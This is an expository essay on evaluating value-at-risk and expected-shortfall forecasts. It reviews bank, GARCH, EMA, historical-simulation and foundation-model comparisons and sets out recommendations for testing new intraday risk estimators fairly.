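Banks know their current positions, which should give them an advantage over a model that uses only past profits and losses. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) tested for this advantage in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, using the daily trading results and 1% VaR forecasts of six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000.

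The banks' VaR forecasts were usually too cautious. At four banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the actual 1% quantile of trading results. Losses exceeded VaR on less than 0.5% of days on average, but almost all of these breaches fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. At two banks, the losses that breached VaR exceeded it by an average of more than two standard deviations of daily trading results.

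Berkowitz and O'Brien compared these forecasts with a GARCH(1,1) model of each bank's profits and losses, combined with a simple model of the average result. The GARCH model used the normal multiplier of 2.33 and ignored the bank's positions. Its breach rate averaged about 1%, and its average VaR was smaller at five of the six banks. The smaller VaRs did not lead to larger total or maximum losses beyond VaR, because the GARCH forecasts rose more quickly when volatility increased.

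The GARCH model had two advantages. Its first 165 forecasts, which ran to the third week of August 1998 at most of the banks, used coefficients fitted to those same days. The trading results also included fee income, which the banks' VaR models left out. Even so, the results reflect poorly on the banks' far more detailed models. The study didn't test an EMA or historical simulation on the banks' trading results, so it doesn't show how either would have ranked.

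The banks' caution raised their capital requirements. *Forecasting Value-at-Risk with Time-Varying Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis* (Gabrielsen, Zagaglia and colleagues, 2012) describes capital rules that multiply a bank's average VaR by 3 if it has up to four breaches in 250 days, and by at most 4 if it has more. The heaviest penalty for breaches therefore raises this part of the requirement by a third, while overstating VaR by 60% raises it by 60%.

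A later study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), did include historical simulation. It examined five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis, three of which used the standard form of the method. Over the whole period, the breach rate was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks, so those four would have passed a test that only counts breaches. But almost every breach occurred after the crisis began in June 2007.

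O'Brien and Szerszen also applied historical simulation and GARCH directly to each bank's past profits and losses. Before the crisis, both methods were more accurate than the banks' own forecasts, which had almost no breaches. During the crisis, historical simulation had too many breaches, and they came in clusters. GARCH also had too many, but its breaches did not cluster and were fewer than those of historical simulation or the banks' models.

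Knowing their positions still helped the banks. Their VaR forecasts had the wrong average level but predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than the simple models did. During the crisis, GARCH overreacted to large one-day losses, as an EMA of squared returns can, and a GARCH model with a separately fitted tail understated ES.

### Contests on market returns

Gabrielsen and colleagues compared an EMA, historical simulation and GARCH on five share indices over 500 days from mid-2009 to mid-2011. Their one-day and ten-day results for the FTSE 100 appear to be swapped, because the breach rates labelled one-day are fractions of 491, the number of ten-day periods, and those labelled ten-day are fractions of 500, the number of days. With those figures swapped back, the average breach rates for the one-day 1% VaR were 2.2% for the EMA with normal tails, 1.8% for GARCH with normal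 tails and 1.7% for historical simulation.

An EMA that also tracked skewness and kurtosis had the lowest breach rate, 1.6%. Part of its advantage may come from refitting the decay factors rather than from describing the tails better. Losses exceeded the ten-day VaR about 3.0% of the time with historical simulation and about 0.4% with the ordinary EMA. The ten-day periods overlap, so these figures are based on very few independent outcomes.

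In this test, filtered historical simulation surprisingly did slightly worse than the plain version. Gabrielsen and colleagues don't specify the volatility model they used for rescaling, so the result is weak evidence against the method. In 2006 Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella compared many VaR methods on the NASDAQ index and found that a form of filtered historical simulation came close to the best method, a heavy-tailed GARCH model with a separate model for the most extreme scaled returns. O'Brien and Szerszen similarly conclude from the wider literature that GARCH volatility forecasts improve VaR and that non-normal tails improve it further.

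*When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* ranks the simple methods most clearly. It tests VaR and ES forecasts at the 2.5% level on four portfolios of exchange-traded funds over 3,772 days from 2011 to 2025. Each forecast uses the latest 756 days of returns. The table gives results for a portfolio of 60% US shares and 40% long-term government bonds. A lower joint loss is better.

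| Method | Average joint VaR-ES loss | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | −3.972 | 2.49% |
| EMA, normal tails | −4.109 | 3.29% |
| GARCH, normal tails | −4.175 | 3.00% |
| GARCH, Student t tails | −4.183 | 2.86% |
| Separate GARCH models, equally weighted correlations | −4.166 | 3.13% |
| Separate GARCH models, EMA correlations | −4.203 | 2.68% |

Historical simulation has a breach rate very close to the target, but the worst forecasting loss of the twelve methods in the full comparison. Its breaches come at the wrong times, and a test of whether earlier information predicts them decisively rejects the method. The EMA has the second-worst loss.

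Normal tails explain only a small part of the EMA's poor result. Switching GARCH from normal to Student t tails lowers the joint loss by 0.008, while switching from the EMA to GARCH with the same normal tails lowers it by 0.066. In the earlier Student t example, using the normal multipliers would raise the expected joint loss by only about 0.013. The gap between the EMA and GARCH probably comes from calm periods, when the EMA can fall very low but the constant in GARCH limits the decline. When volatility then rises suddenly, the joint loss heavily penalises an ES forecast that is too mild.

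The EMA did much better at estimating correlations. The last two rows of the table use the same GARCH volatility forecasts for each fund, so only the correlations differ. An EMA with a decay factor of 0.94 improved the loss by 0.037 compared with weighting all 756 days equally. This portfolio mixes shares and bonds, whose correlation can change a lot. The EMA had no such clear advantage on the other three portfolios.

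Combining the two correlation estimates was a safe choice, but using machine learning to set their weights added little. On the stock-bond portfolio, a boosted-tree model that changed the weights each day had an average loss only 0.0017 lower than an equal mixture. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0035 lower to 0.0002 higher.

Model confidence sets excluded the EMA with normal tails on all four portfolios, but excluded historical simulation only on the stock-bond portfolio. Historical simulation may have stayed in the other three sets because its losses differed too erratically from those of the other methods for the test to rule it out, not because it was better. GARCH, with either normal or Student t tails, stayed in all four sets.

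GARCH performed differently in a larger test on individual shares. In *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024) tested Google's foundation model TimesFM on the S&P 100 global share index and 91 of its members. They fine-tuned the model on returns from 2005 to 2014, then made 2,268 daily forecasts for each series from January 2015 to September 2023.

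The strongest competing model was a generalised autoregressive score (GAS) model, in which VaR and ES are fixed multiples of a single risk level. That level falls slightly after each day without a VaR breach and rises after a breach by an amount that depends on the size of the loss. The comparison also included 512-day historical simulation and three GARCH models, but no EMA.

The table shows each method's pinball loss divided by that of historical simulation, averaged over the 92 series. A ratio below one means the method did better than historical simulation. The last two columns show the number of series that passed each test of the 1% VaR at the 5% significance level. The dynamic test checks whether earlier breaches or forecasts predict later breaches.

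| Method | Loss ratio, 1% VaR | Loss ratio, 5% VaR | Passed breach count | Passed dynamic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 64 | 3 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned for one day | 0.905 | 0.944 | 65 | 40 |
| GAS | 0.909 | 0.937 | 56 | 43 |
| GARCH, skewed t tails | 0.988 | 1.101 | 56 | 37 |
| GARCH, filtered historical simulation | 0.991 | 1.099 | 55 | 37 |
| GARCH, normal tails | 1.021 | 1.098 | 11 | 6 |

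TimesFM and GAS were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat historical simulation. Historical simulation passed the breach-count test on more series than GAS did, but it passed the dynamic test on only three series. Without fine-tuning, TimesFM could forecast only the 10% VaR, and it did slightly worse than both GAS and the fine-tuned version.

The normal-tailed GARCH model shows the pattern that Pafka and Kondor described. It passed the breach-count test on 67 series at the 5% level but on only 11 at the 1% level. At the 10% level, where the normal VaR overstates the risk, it passed on 31.

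GARCH's higher average loss at the 5% level is only weak evidence that historical simulation is better. Goel and colleagues estimated the GARCH coefficients once, on data up to 2014, and kept them for almost nine years, while the historical window moved forward every day. A minority of shares also had very large GARCH losses, which raised the average. The median loss at 5% was 0.199 for all three GARCH models and 0.202 for historical simulation.

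Historical simulation was also the benchmark in a much larger comparison. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, produced forecasts at the 2.5% level from 90 methods for six share indices. The pool included four versions of historical simulation, an EMA with normal tails, and many GARCH and CAViaR models, some of which used intraday data. They tested the forecasts on the final 1,800 days, ending in May 2022.

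Choosing the method with the best recent record gave a pinball loss 15.4% lower than 250-day historical simulation. The reduction was 16.0% from averaging all 90 forecasts and 16.4% from the best weighted combination. These are large gains over a weak benchmark. Taylor and Wang don't report losses for the individual methods, so it is unclear where the EMA ranked or how much the combinations would gain over it.

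For the FTSE 100, weights based on past accuracy gave the simple methods little influence. GARCH models that used realised variance and responded more strongly to falls than to rises received some of the largest weights. The simple methods received more weight when Taylor and Wang estimated separate weights for VaR and for the distance between VaR and ES. The simple methods may therefore contribute more to forecasting the shape of the tail than to tracking changes in its level.

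Taylor and Wang chose six varied methods, including the EMA and 250-day historical simulation, and found that combining them worked better than combining all 90 when past accuracy determined the weights. Across five loss functions, the best combination of the six had an average skill score of 14.9%, compared with 14.5% for the best combination of all 90. With 900 days of data for estimation instead of 1,800, the scores were 17.4% and 16.0%. Taylor and Wang did not test the other four methods without the two simple ones, so it is unclear whether the EMA and historical simulation improved the forecasts or the weighting merely limited their influence.

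## Using simple forecasters to test a new way of estimating risk

Most of the comparisons so far tested whether a new model's forecasts had a lower loss than the simple rule's. Researchers can also use the rule to test a new way of measuring each day's risk. They apply the same rule to the new estimates and to an older method's estimates, then score both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. Any difference in loss therefore comes from the estimates.

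Beating a rival shows that a whole method forecasts well, but not whether the estimator or the forecaster is responsible. When two estimators are compared using the same forecaster, a lower loss is due to the estimator, though both sets of forecasts may still be poor.

The choice of fixed forecaster also affects how good an estimator appears. The table shows the typical error in forecasting tomorrow's true variance in the earlier example, where the variance moves slowly.

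| Daily estimate | EMA, newest-value weight 0.06 | EMA, newest-value weight 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 36% | 74% |
| Realised variance, 78 returns | 26% | 14% |

Realised variance is the better estimator in both columns, but its advantage looks modest in the first and very large in the second. When the difference between estimators is less clear-cut, the choice of forecaster can change which one appears better.

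### Two estimators of a day's tail risk

Gatta and colleagues used fixed forecasters to compare their estimator of daily VaR and ES with an older one, which Dimitriadis and Halbleib proposed in *Realized Quantiles* (2022). Both estimators use prices recorded every minute and begin by dividing the trading day into 39, 78 or 130 intervals. The intervals can have equal length, equal trading volume or equal price variation. The last two kinds are shorter when the market is busy.

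The older method takes a quantile of the interval returns and scales it up to a day. Gatta and colleagues test a version that multiplies the quantile by the square root of the number of intervals. If the 5% quantile of 78 returns is −0.20%, the day's 5% VaR is −0.20% × √78, or about −1.8%.

This scaling assumes that daily returns have the same distribution as short returns, only wider. But the sum of many heavy-tailed returns is closer to normal than the individual returns are. If the short returns are independent and follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, their 5% quantile is 1.36 volatilities below zero and their 1% quantile is 2.62 below. The daily return's quantiles are closer to the normal distribution's 1.64 and 2.33. The scaled-up VaR therefore understates the loss at the 5% level and overstates it at the 1% level.

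The new method avoids this by fitting a Student t distribution to the interval returns and working out the distribution of their sum. It has an optional filter for correlation between neighbouring returns. It also needs an assumption about the average return, or drift. Gatta and colleagues set the drift to zero or use an EMA of past daily returns with a span of 5 or 21 days, because using the day's own average would centre the distribution on the return that actually happened.

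These options give 54 versions of the new estimator, compared with nine of the older one.

### Why same-day loss can't judge an estimator

The test needs a forecaster because scoring Tuesday's estimated VaR against Tuesday's return would be misleading. The estimator has already used Tuesday's prices, which include that return. Pinball loss is zero when VaR equals the return, so a method that reported each day's return as its VaR would get a perfect score. After a 1% rise, it would give a VaR of +1%, which is useless as a measure of risk.

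Gatta and colleagues use simulated returns, whose true risk they know, to show the problem. With heavy-tailed returns and 39 intervals a day, they scored the true VaR and ES and seven estimators by the same-day joint loss at the 2.5% level. The true values had the worst loss, 2.01, and the older estimator had the best, 1.23.

An estimator can therefore have a low same-day loss and still make large errors in VaR. At the 1% level in the same simulation, the older estimator had about half the pinball loss of the new estimator's simplest version, but its typical error in VaR was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the new one.

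Counting same-day breaches isn't a safe alternative. On real bank stocks with equally long intervals and no filter, the new estimator had breach rates at the 5% level of 5.1% to 5.7% with a five-day drift and 3.5% to 3.8% with zero drift. The five-day drift looked better because its rates were closer to 5%, yet it gave worse forecasts of the next day's VaR with every forecaster that Gatta and colleagues tried.

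Forecasting solves the problem because Tuesday's estimate can't contain Wednesday's return. The price is that the loss now depends on the forecaster as well.

### The results with three forecasters

Gatta and colleagues ran their tests on eight US bank stocks and ten large Nasdaq stocks, using data mostly from 1998 to 2020. They used an AR(1), an EMA and the random-walk rule to turn each day's estimates into forecasts for the next day. The table gives the lowest average pinball loss among the versions of each estimator.

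| Stocks and VaR level | AR(1), new | AR(1), older | EMA, new | EMA, older | Random walk, new | Random walk, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, 5% | 1.848 | 1.859 | 1.844 | 1.842 | 1.851 | 1.851 |
| Banks, 2.5% | 1.103 | 1.140 | 1.094 | 1.109 | 1.099 | 1.119 |
| Banks, 1% | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.541 | 0.564 | 0.544 | 0.574 |
| Nasdaq, 5% | 1.808 | 1.801 | 1.935 | 1.921 | 1.943 | 1.935 |
| Nasdaq, 2.5% | 1.074 | 1.081 | 1.146 | 1.146 | 1.152 | 1.158 |
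| Nasdaq, 1% | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.563 | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.585 |

The new estimator has the lower loss in 12 of the 18 comparisons and the older one in four, with two ties. At the 1% level, the new estimator's loss is 2% to 8% lower. At the 5% level, the two losses are always within 1% of each other.

The number of returns in the tail probably explains much of this pattern. One per cent of 130 returns is barely more than one return, so the older method has very little data to use, whereas a fitted distribution uses all 130. Five per cent is six or seven returns, which is enough to estimate a quantile reasonably well. With 130 intervals, the older estimator's best 5% losses on the Nasdaq stocks are 1.801, 1.921 and 1.935 under the three forecasters, compared with 1.813, 1.943 and 1.954 for the new estimator.

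The table gives the new estimator an advantage because it had 54 chances to produce a low loss, while the older one had nine. A fairer comparison pairs the older estimator with the simplest version of the new one, which has no drift or filter, on the same intervals. The new estimator then has the lower loss in 32 of 54 pairs at the 5% level and 47 of 54 at the 1% level. The pairs are far from independent because they share the same stocks and mostly the same days, but they suggest a real advantage in the extreme tail.

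The results for ES are more favourable to the new estimator. Its best version has a lower joint VaR-ES loss than the best version of the older estimator in both groups of stocks, at both levels tested and under all three forecasters. This includes the Nasdaq stocks at the 5% level, where the older estimator does better on VaR alone.

The EMA gives the newest estimate a weight of 0.9, so its forecasts are nearly the same as the random walk's, and agreement between the two adds almost nothing to the evidence. For one version of the new estimator on the bank stocks, the 5% loss is 1.865 under the EMA and 1.867 under the random walk, compared with 1.848 under the AR(1).

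Even so, this slight smoothing seems to help. At the 5% level, the EMA has a lower loss than the random-walk rule in all 126 comparisons, which cover every version of both estimators in both groups of stocks. The best weight on the newest estimate is therefore probably below 0.9. An EMA with more smoothing would have forecast better and been a more informative test.

### Why the ranking depends on the forecaster

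The random-walk forecast is the latest estimate, so it includes all of that estimate's noise and any bias. An AR(1) forecast lies between the latest estimate and the average of past estimates. Noise lowers the fitted slope, so the AR(1) forecast puts less weight on the latest estimate when the estimator is noisier.

Whether the AR(1) also corrects bias depends on how the analyst fits it. Suppose the estimated VaR is always 20% too mild. An AR(1) fitted to the next day's returns by pinball loss can correct this by scaling the estimate up. Gatta and colleagues instead describe fitting it to the series of estimates. It then predicts the next estimate, which is also 20% too mild, so the bias remains.

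These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose true risk has a variance of 1 around its long-run mean and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days. Estimator A is right on average, and its noise has a variance of 0.5. Estimator B is 0.5 too high on average, but its noise has a variance of only 0.1. The table gives the mean squared error in forecasting the next day's true risk.

| Forecaster | Estimator A (noisy) | Estimator B (biased) |
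|---|---|---|
| Random-walk rule | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| EMA, newest-value weight 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| EMA, newest-value weight 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AR(1) fitted to the estimates | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| AR(1) that also corrects the level | 0.46 | 0.26 |

B does better with the first two forecasters because they remove little of A's noise. Stronger smoothing puts A ahead. Correcting the level then puts B far ahead, because B's only serious fault was an error in level, which is easy to fix. A researcher who used only one of these forecasters could honestly report either estimator as better, depending on which forecaster they chose.

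The real data show a similar pattern for the drift setting. The next table gives the 5% loss on the bank stocks for the new estimator with the filter and 39 intervals of equal price variation.

| Drift | AR(1) | EMA | Random-walk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.864 | 1.853 | 1.855 |
| EMA of returns, 21 days | 1.848 | 1.865 | 1.867 |
| EMA of returns, 5 days | 1.900 | 1.932 | 1.941 |

The 21-day drift is the best choice under the AR(1), but zero drift is better under the other two.

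An average of so few daily returns is a very noisy estimate of drift, with a typical error of about 45% of daily volatility for a span of 5 days and 22% for a span of 21. In the simulations with normal returns, 39 intervals and no filter, the typical error in VaR is 0.25 percentage points with zero drift, 0.36 with the 21-day drift and 0.60 with the 5-day drift. As expected, this noise matters less under the AR(1), where the 5-day drift raises the loss in the table by 1.9%, compared with 4.6% under the random-walk rule.

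Shrinking the noise doesn't explain why the 21-day drift actually helps under the AR(1). The drift may help because it reflects the direction of recent returns. After a month of falling prices it is negative, which makes the VaR more severe, and share volatility tends to rise after falls. The random-walk rule may also gain from this but lose more to the noise.

The test periods may also differ. Gatta and colleagues trained the AR(1) on five years of data at a time and the EMA on one, so the AR(1) tests may exclude some early years. On the Nasdaq stocks, losses at the 5% level are roughly 6% to 11% lower under the AR(1) than under the EMA, whichever estimator supplies the data. This could be simply because the AR(1) tests left out the turbulent years around 2000. Comparing estimators under the same forecaster is therefore safer than comparing forecasters.

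The random-walk rule can also do worse on the joint loss. For one version of the new estimator on the bank stocks, with 78 intervals, switching from the EMA to the random-walk rule raises the 5% joint loss from 1.176 to 1.260. The same switch adds less than 0.02 with 39 or 130 intervals, and the pinball loss barely changes in all three cases. The most likely cause of the larger increase at 78 intervals is an ES estimate close to zero on a day or two, which the joint loss penalizes severely. An EMA with even a 10% weight on the past would keep the forecast away from zero.

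### What the comparison leaves unproved

Gatta and colleagues don't test whether the differences in forecast loss are statistically significant. They report tests of ES, but those compare each day's estimate with the same day's return. The differences of less than 1% at the 5% level could easily be due to chance.

The 18 stocks provide less evidence than 18 independent stocks would, because bank shares tend to fall together. If the loss differences of eight stocks have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, they provide about as much information as one and a half independent stocks. A reasonable test would average the loss differences across stocks each day and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting daily series.

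A larger gap is that every forecast in the comparison uses minute-by-minute data, with no GARCH model, historical simulation or EMA of squared daily returns. The results therefore can't show whether either estimator forecasts VaR better than a cheap method based on closing prices, which a bank would want to know before paying for the data. The comparison also lacks a model that multiplies realised volatility by a fixed number.

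The two estimators don't use exactly the same information either. The 5-day and 21-day drifts are calculated from past daily returns, which the older estimator doesn't use. On the bank stocks at the 5% level, the new estimator's best result under the AR(1) is 1.848 with the 21-day drift and 1.864 with zero drift, while the older estimator's best is 1.859. The new estimator's lead here therefore depends on the extra information, which might have improved the older one as well.

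*How Informative Is High-Frequency Data for Tail Risk Estimation and Forecasting?* (2018), an earlier version of Dimitriadis and Halbleib's work, compared the older estimator with a standard model that combines forecasts of the mean and volatility with a tail quantile. Their estimator did significantly better on one exchange rate and two stocks. This makes it more plausible that the new estimator would also beat such a model, but doesn't establish it, because the assets and the details of the method differ.

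Pirlet (2025), in *An empirical analysis of tail risk forecasting using realized quantiles*, independently rebuilt the older estimator and applied it to 55 US stocks from 2009 to 2019. There, intervals based on market activity clearly beat equally long ones for the 1% VaR. Gatta and colleagues' results don't show this advantage. With 130 intervals under the AR(1), the older estimator's 1% loss on the bank stocks is 0.598 with equally long intervals, 0.636 with equal volume and 0.675 with equal price variation. The best way to divide the day is evidently unsettled, which is another reason to be wary of results that depend on picking the best version afterwards.

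### Settle the question before seeing the results

Tests would be better if researchers first stated what role the simple rule plays. To show that a new estimator measures risk better, they should feed it and the older estimators into the same simple rule and compare the forecasts. To show that banks should use the new method, they should also compare it with the simple rule run on its usual input. An EMA of squared daily returns with Student t tails would be a sensible choice. Many papers need both tests.

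All forecasts should have the same target and use information up to the same cut-off. Gatta and colleagues measure risk from the market's open to its close, so a competing method based on daily returns should also forecast the open-to-close return. A method that forecasts the full 24-hour return would appear to overestimate risk because it covers a longer period, even if its forecasts were accurate for that period.

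Small differences in timing also matter. Upadhyay scored every forecast of price changes against the same outcomes and gave the foundation models only completed one-minute bars. Two of the baselines also had access to the next minute's opening price, so Upadhyay excluded them from the final comparison.

The researcher should then choose the number of intervals, the drift and every other setting before looking at the test data. Otherwise the method with the most versions has an unfair advantage. Upadhyay fixed the data splits before running any model, made all development choices on data up to 2024, and opened the main test set once. The plan was logged only on the author's own computer, with a digital fingerprint to reveal later changes. This is weaker protection than registration with a third party, but still much better than choosing the best of 54 versions afterwards.

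A long enough sample can make a trivial gain look important, so it also helps to decide in advance how large a gain would matter. For volatility forecasts, Upadhyay set the threshold at a 2% reduction in QLIKE. On S&P 500 futures, the foundation model Moirai 2.0 beat HAR by 1.9%, which was statistically significant but missed the threshold.

### Give every estimator the same help

The researcher can either fix the EMA's decay factor in advance or tune it on training data, and should report the weight on the newest value because notation for the decay factor varies. A fixed weight keeps the comparison simple but favours estimators whose noise happens to suit it. Tuning the weight separately for each estimator shows how useful each one is when smoothed appropriately. Reporting both sets of results takes little extra work.

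The test needs several forecasters that smooth by different amounts, since two that smooth almost equally are hardly better than one. A useful set would include the random-walk rule, an EMA that gives the newest estimate a weight of perhaps 0.3 or 0.4, a slower EMA and an AR(1). If one estimator does better under all four, its advantage probably doesn't depend on the choice of forecaster. If it does better only under the random-walk rule, its main advantage is probably low noise, and smoothing the older estimator may be a simpler way to get the same result.

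The researcher should also use the same procedure to correct the level of every estimator's forecasts, giving each estimator its own multiplier. For VaR, the researcher can find the multiplier that would have minimised pinball loss over, say, the previous 1,000 days and apply it to the next forecast. A much shorter window would contain too few breaches of a 1% VaR. ES needs a second multiplier.

The loss before level correction shows whether the estimates are usable as they stand, and the loss after it shows whether they follow changes in risk. In Brini's study of volatility, the correction removed the best foundation model's lead at short horizons. If a new estimator's lead also disappears, it may still be useful, but multiplying the older method's estimates by a single number would have improved them just as much.

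### Add a strong rival and test the ingredients

A researcher can use a fixed forecaster to tell which of two estimators is better, but needs a comparison with a strong competing model to tell whether either is worth using. For daily data, GARCH with Student t tails is a reasonable choice. For intraday data, the researcher could use the method in *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (Žikeš and Baruník, 2013), which predicts return quantiles directly from measures of realised volatility.

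*Forecasting Risk Measures Using Intraday Data in a Generalized Autoregressive Score Framework* offers another candidate by adding realised variance to the GAS model of VaR and ES. On four share indices, the resulting models consistently outperformed historical simulation, GARCH and the original GAS model. An estimator that has beaten only an older estimator under the random-walk rule hasn't yet been tested against models like these.

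Each component of the new method should also be tested as a forecaster on its own, as Upadhyay's study did with the EMA in a foundation model's input. The new VaR estimator has at least three components: the volatility of the day's returns, the shape of their tail, and the drift. The most informative control would multiply realised volatility by a constant chosen on training data. If this control forecasts VaR as well as the full method, the daily estimate of the tail's shape adds nothing. This is quite possible, because a few dozen returns are enough to measure a day's volatility fairly well but provide little information about the most extreme 1% of returns.

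Another control would add the same drift to the older estimator. If both improve by the same amount, the credit belongs to the drift.

### Test whether the new forecast adds anything

A new forecast can be less accurate than the baseline and still be useful if its errors differ from the baseline's. Suppose the baseline has an error variance of 1.0, the new forecast has an error variance of 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weighted average of the two puts 41% of the weight on the new forecast and has an error variance of 0.81, which is 19% lower than the baseline's.

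If the new forecast is just the baseline plus unrelated noise, its error variance can also be 1.2, but its errors then have a correlation of 0.91 with the baseline's, and its best weight in a combination with the baseline is zero. Comparing losses directly doesn't distinguish these two cases.

For VaR, the researcher can fit

combined VaR = a + b × baseline VaR + c × new VaR

by pinball loss on training data. If c is close to zero, the new forecast adds little. In 2005 Raffaella Giacomini and Ivana Komunjer published a formal test of this kind for quantile forecasts. A second check is whether the combination has a lower loss than the baseline on new data, since a coefficient can be significant and still too imprecise to help.

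The intercept and slope can improve a combination just by correcting the baseline's level, so the researcher should compare the combination with a baseline corrected in the same way. The baseline also needs a well-chosen decay factor. Under the random-walk rule, averaging any two noisy estimates of the same day's risk reduces noise, but a little more smoothing would too.

The simplest version averages the forecasts equally, without estimating weights. Brini did this with the foundation model TTM and Log-HAR, and the average stayed in the model confidence set for 98% to 100% of the assets, depending on the horizon. A forecaster who uses the average doesn't need to know in advance which model will be better for each asset.

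### Use simulated data with known risk

The true VaR cannot be observed in real returns, so simulations are the only direct check on an estimator's accuracy. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations with normal returns, zero drift and no filter, their method's typical error in the 5% VaR was 33% to 37% smaller than the older estimator's. With heavy-tailed returns, it was 35% to 50% smaller.

The simulations have two limits. First, the new estimator assumes Student t returns, so the heavy-tailed data match its assumptions exactly. The normal data nearly match them too, because a Student t distribution can come very close to a normal one. Second, each simulated series keeps the same parameters for all ten years, so the true risk never changes. The simulations are therefore a fair test of measurement but not of forecasting, because the best forecast of constant risk would be a plain average of all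 past estimates.

The simulated prices lack the trading noise found in returns over very short intervals. In the simulations, dividing the day into more intervals made the new estimator more accurate in nearly every case. On the real stocks, more intervals sometimes raised the forecast loss and sometimes lowered it. A researcher who chose the number of intervals from the simulations would probably have chosen too many for some versions of the estimator.

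A more demanding simulation would let risk vary from day to day, with sudden jumps in some series and slow changes in others, and add realistic trading noise. Some of the data should violate the new estimator's assumptions. The researcher could then run the full procedure on simulated samples as long as the real one and count how often it picks the estimator that is truly more accurate.

Planting a known signal in the data helps show whether a test with a negative result could have missed a real effect. Upadhyay kept the size of each real one-minute return but made its sign match the previous return's sign with a chosen probability. When that probability was 55% or less, even a forecaster that knew the rule failed the study's criteria for detection, so the test could easily have missed a real pattern of that strength. Researchers testing risk estimators could similarly plant an improvement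 of, say, 2% and check whether ten years of data are enough to detect it.
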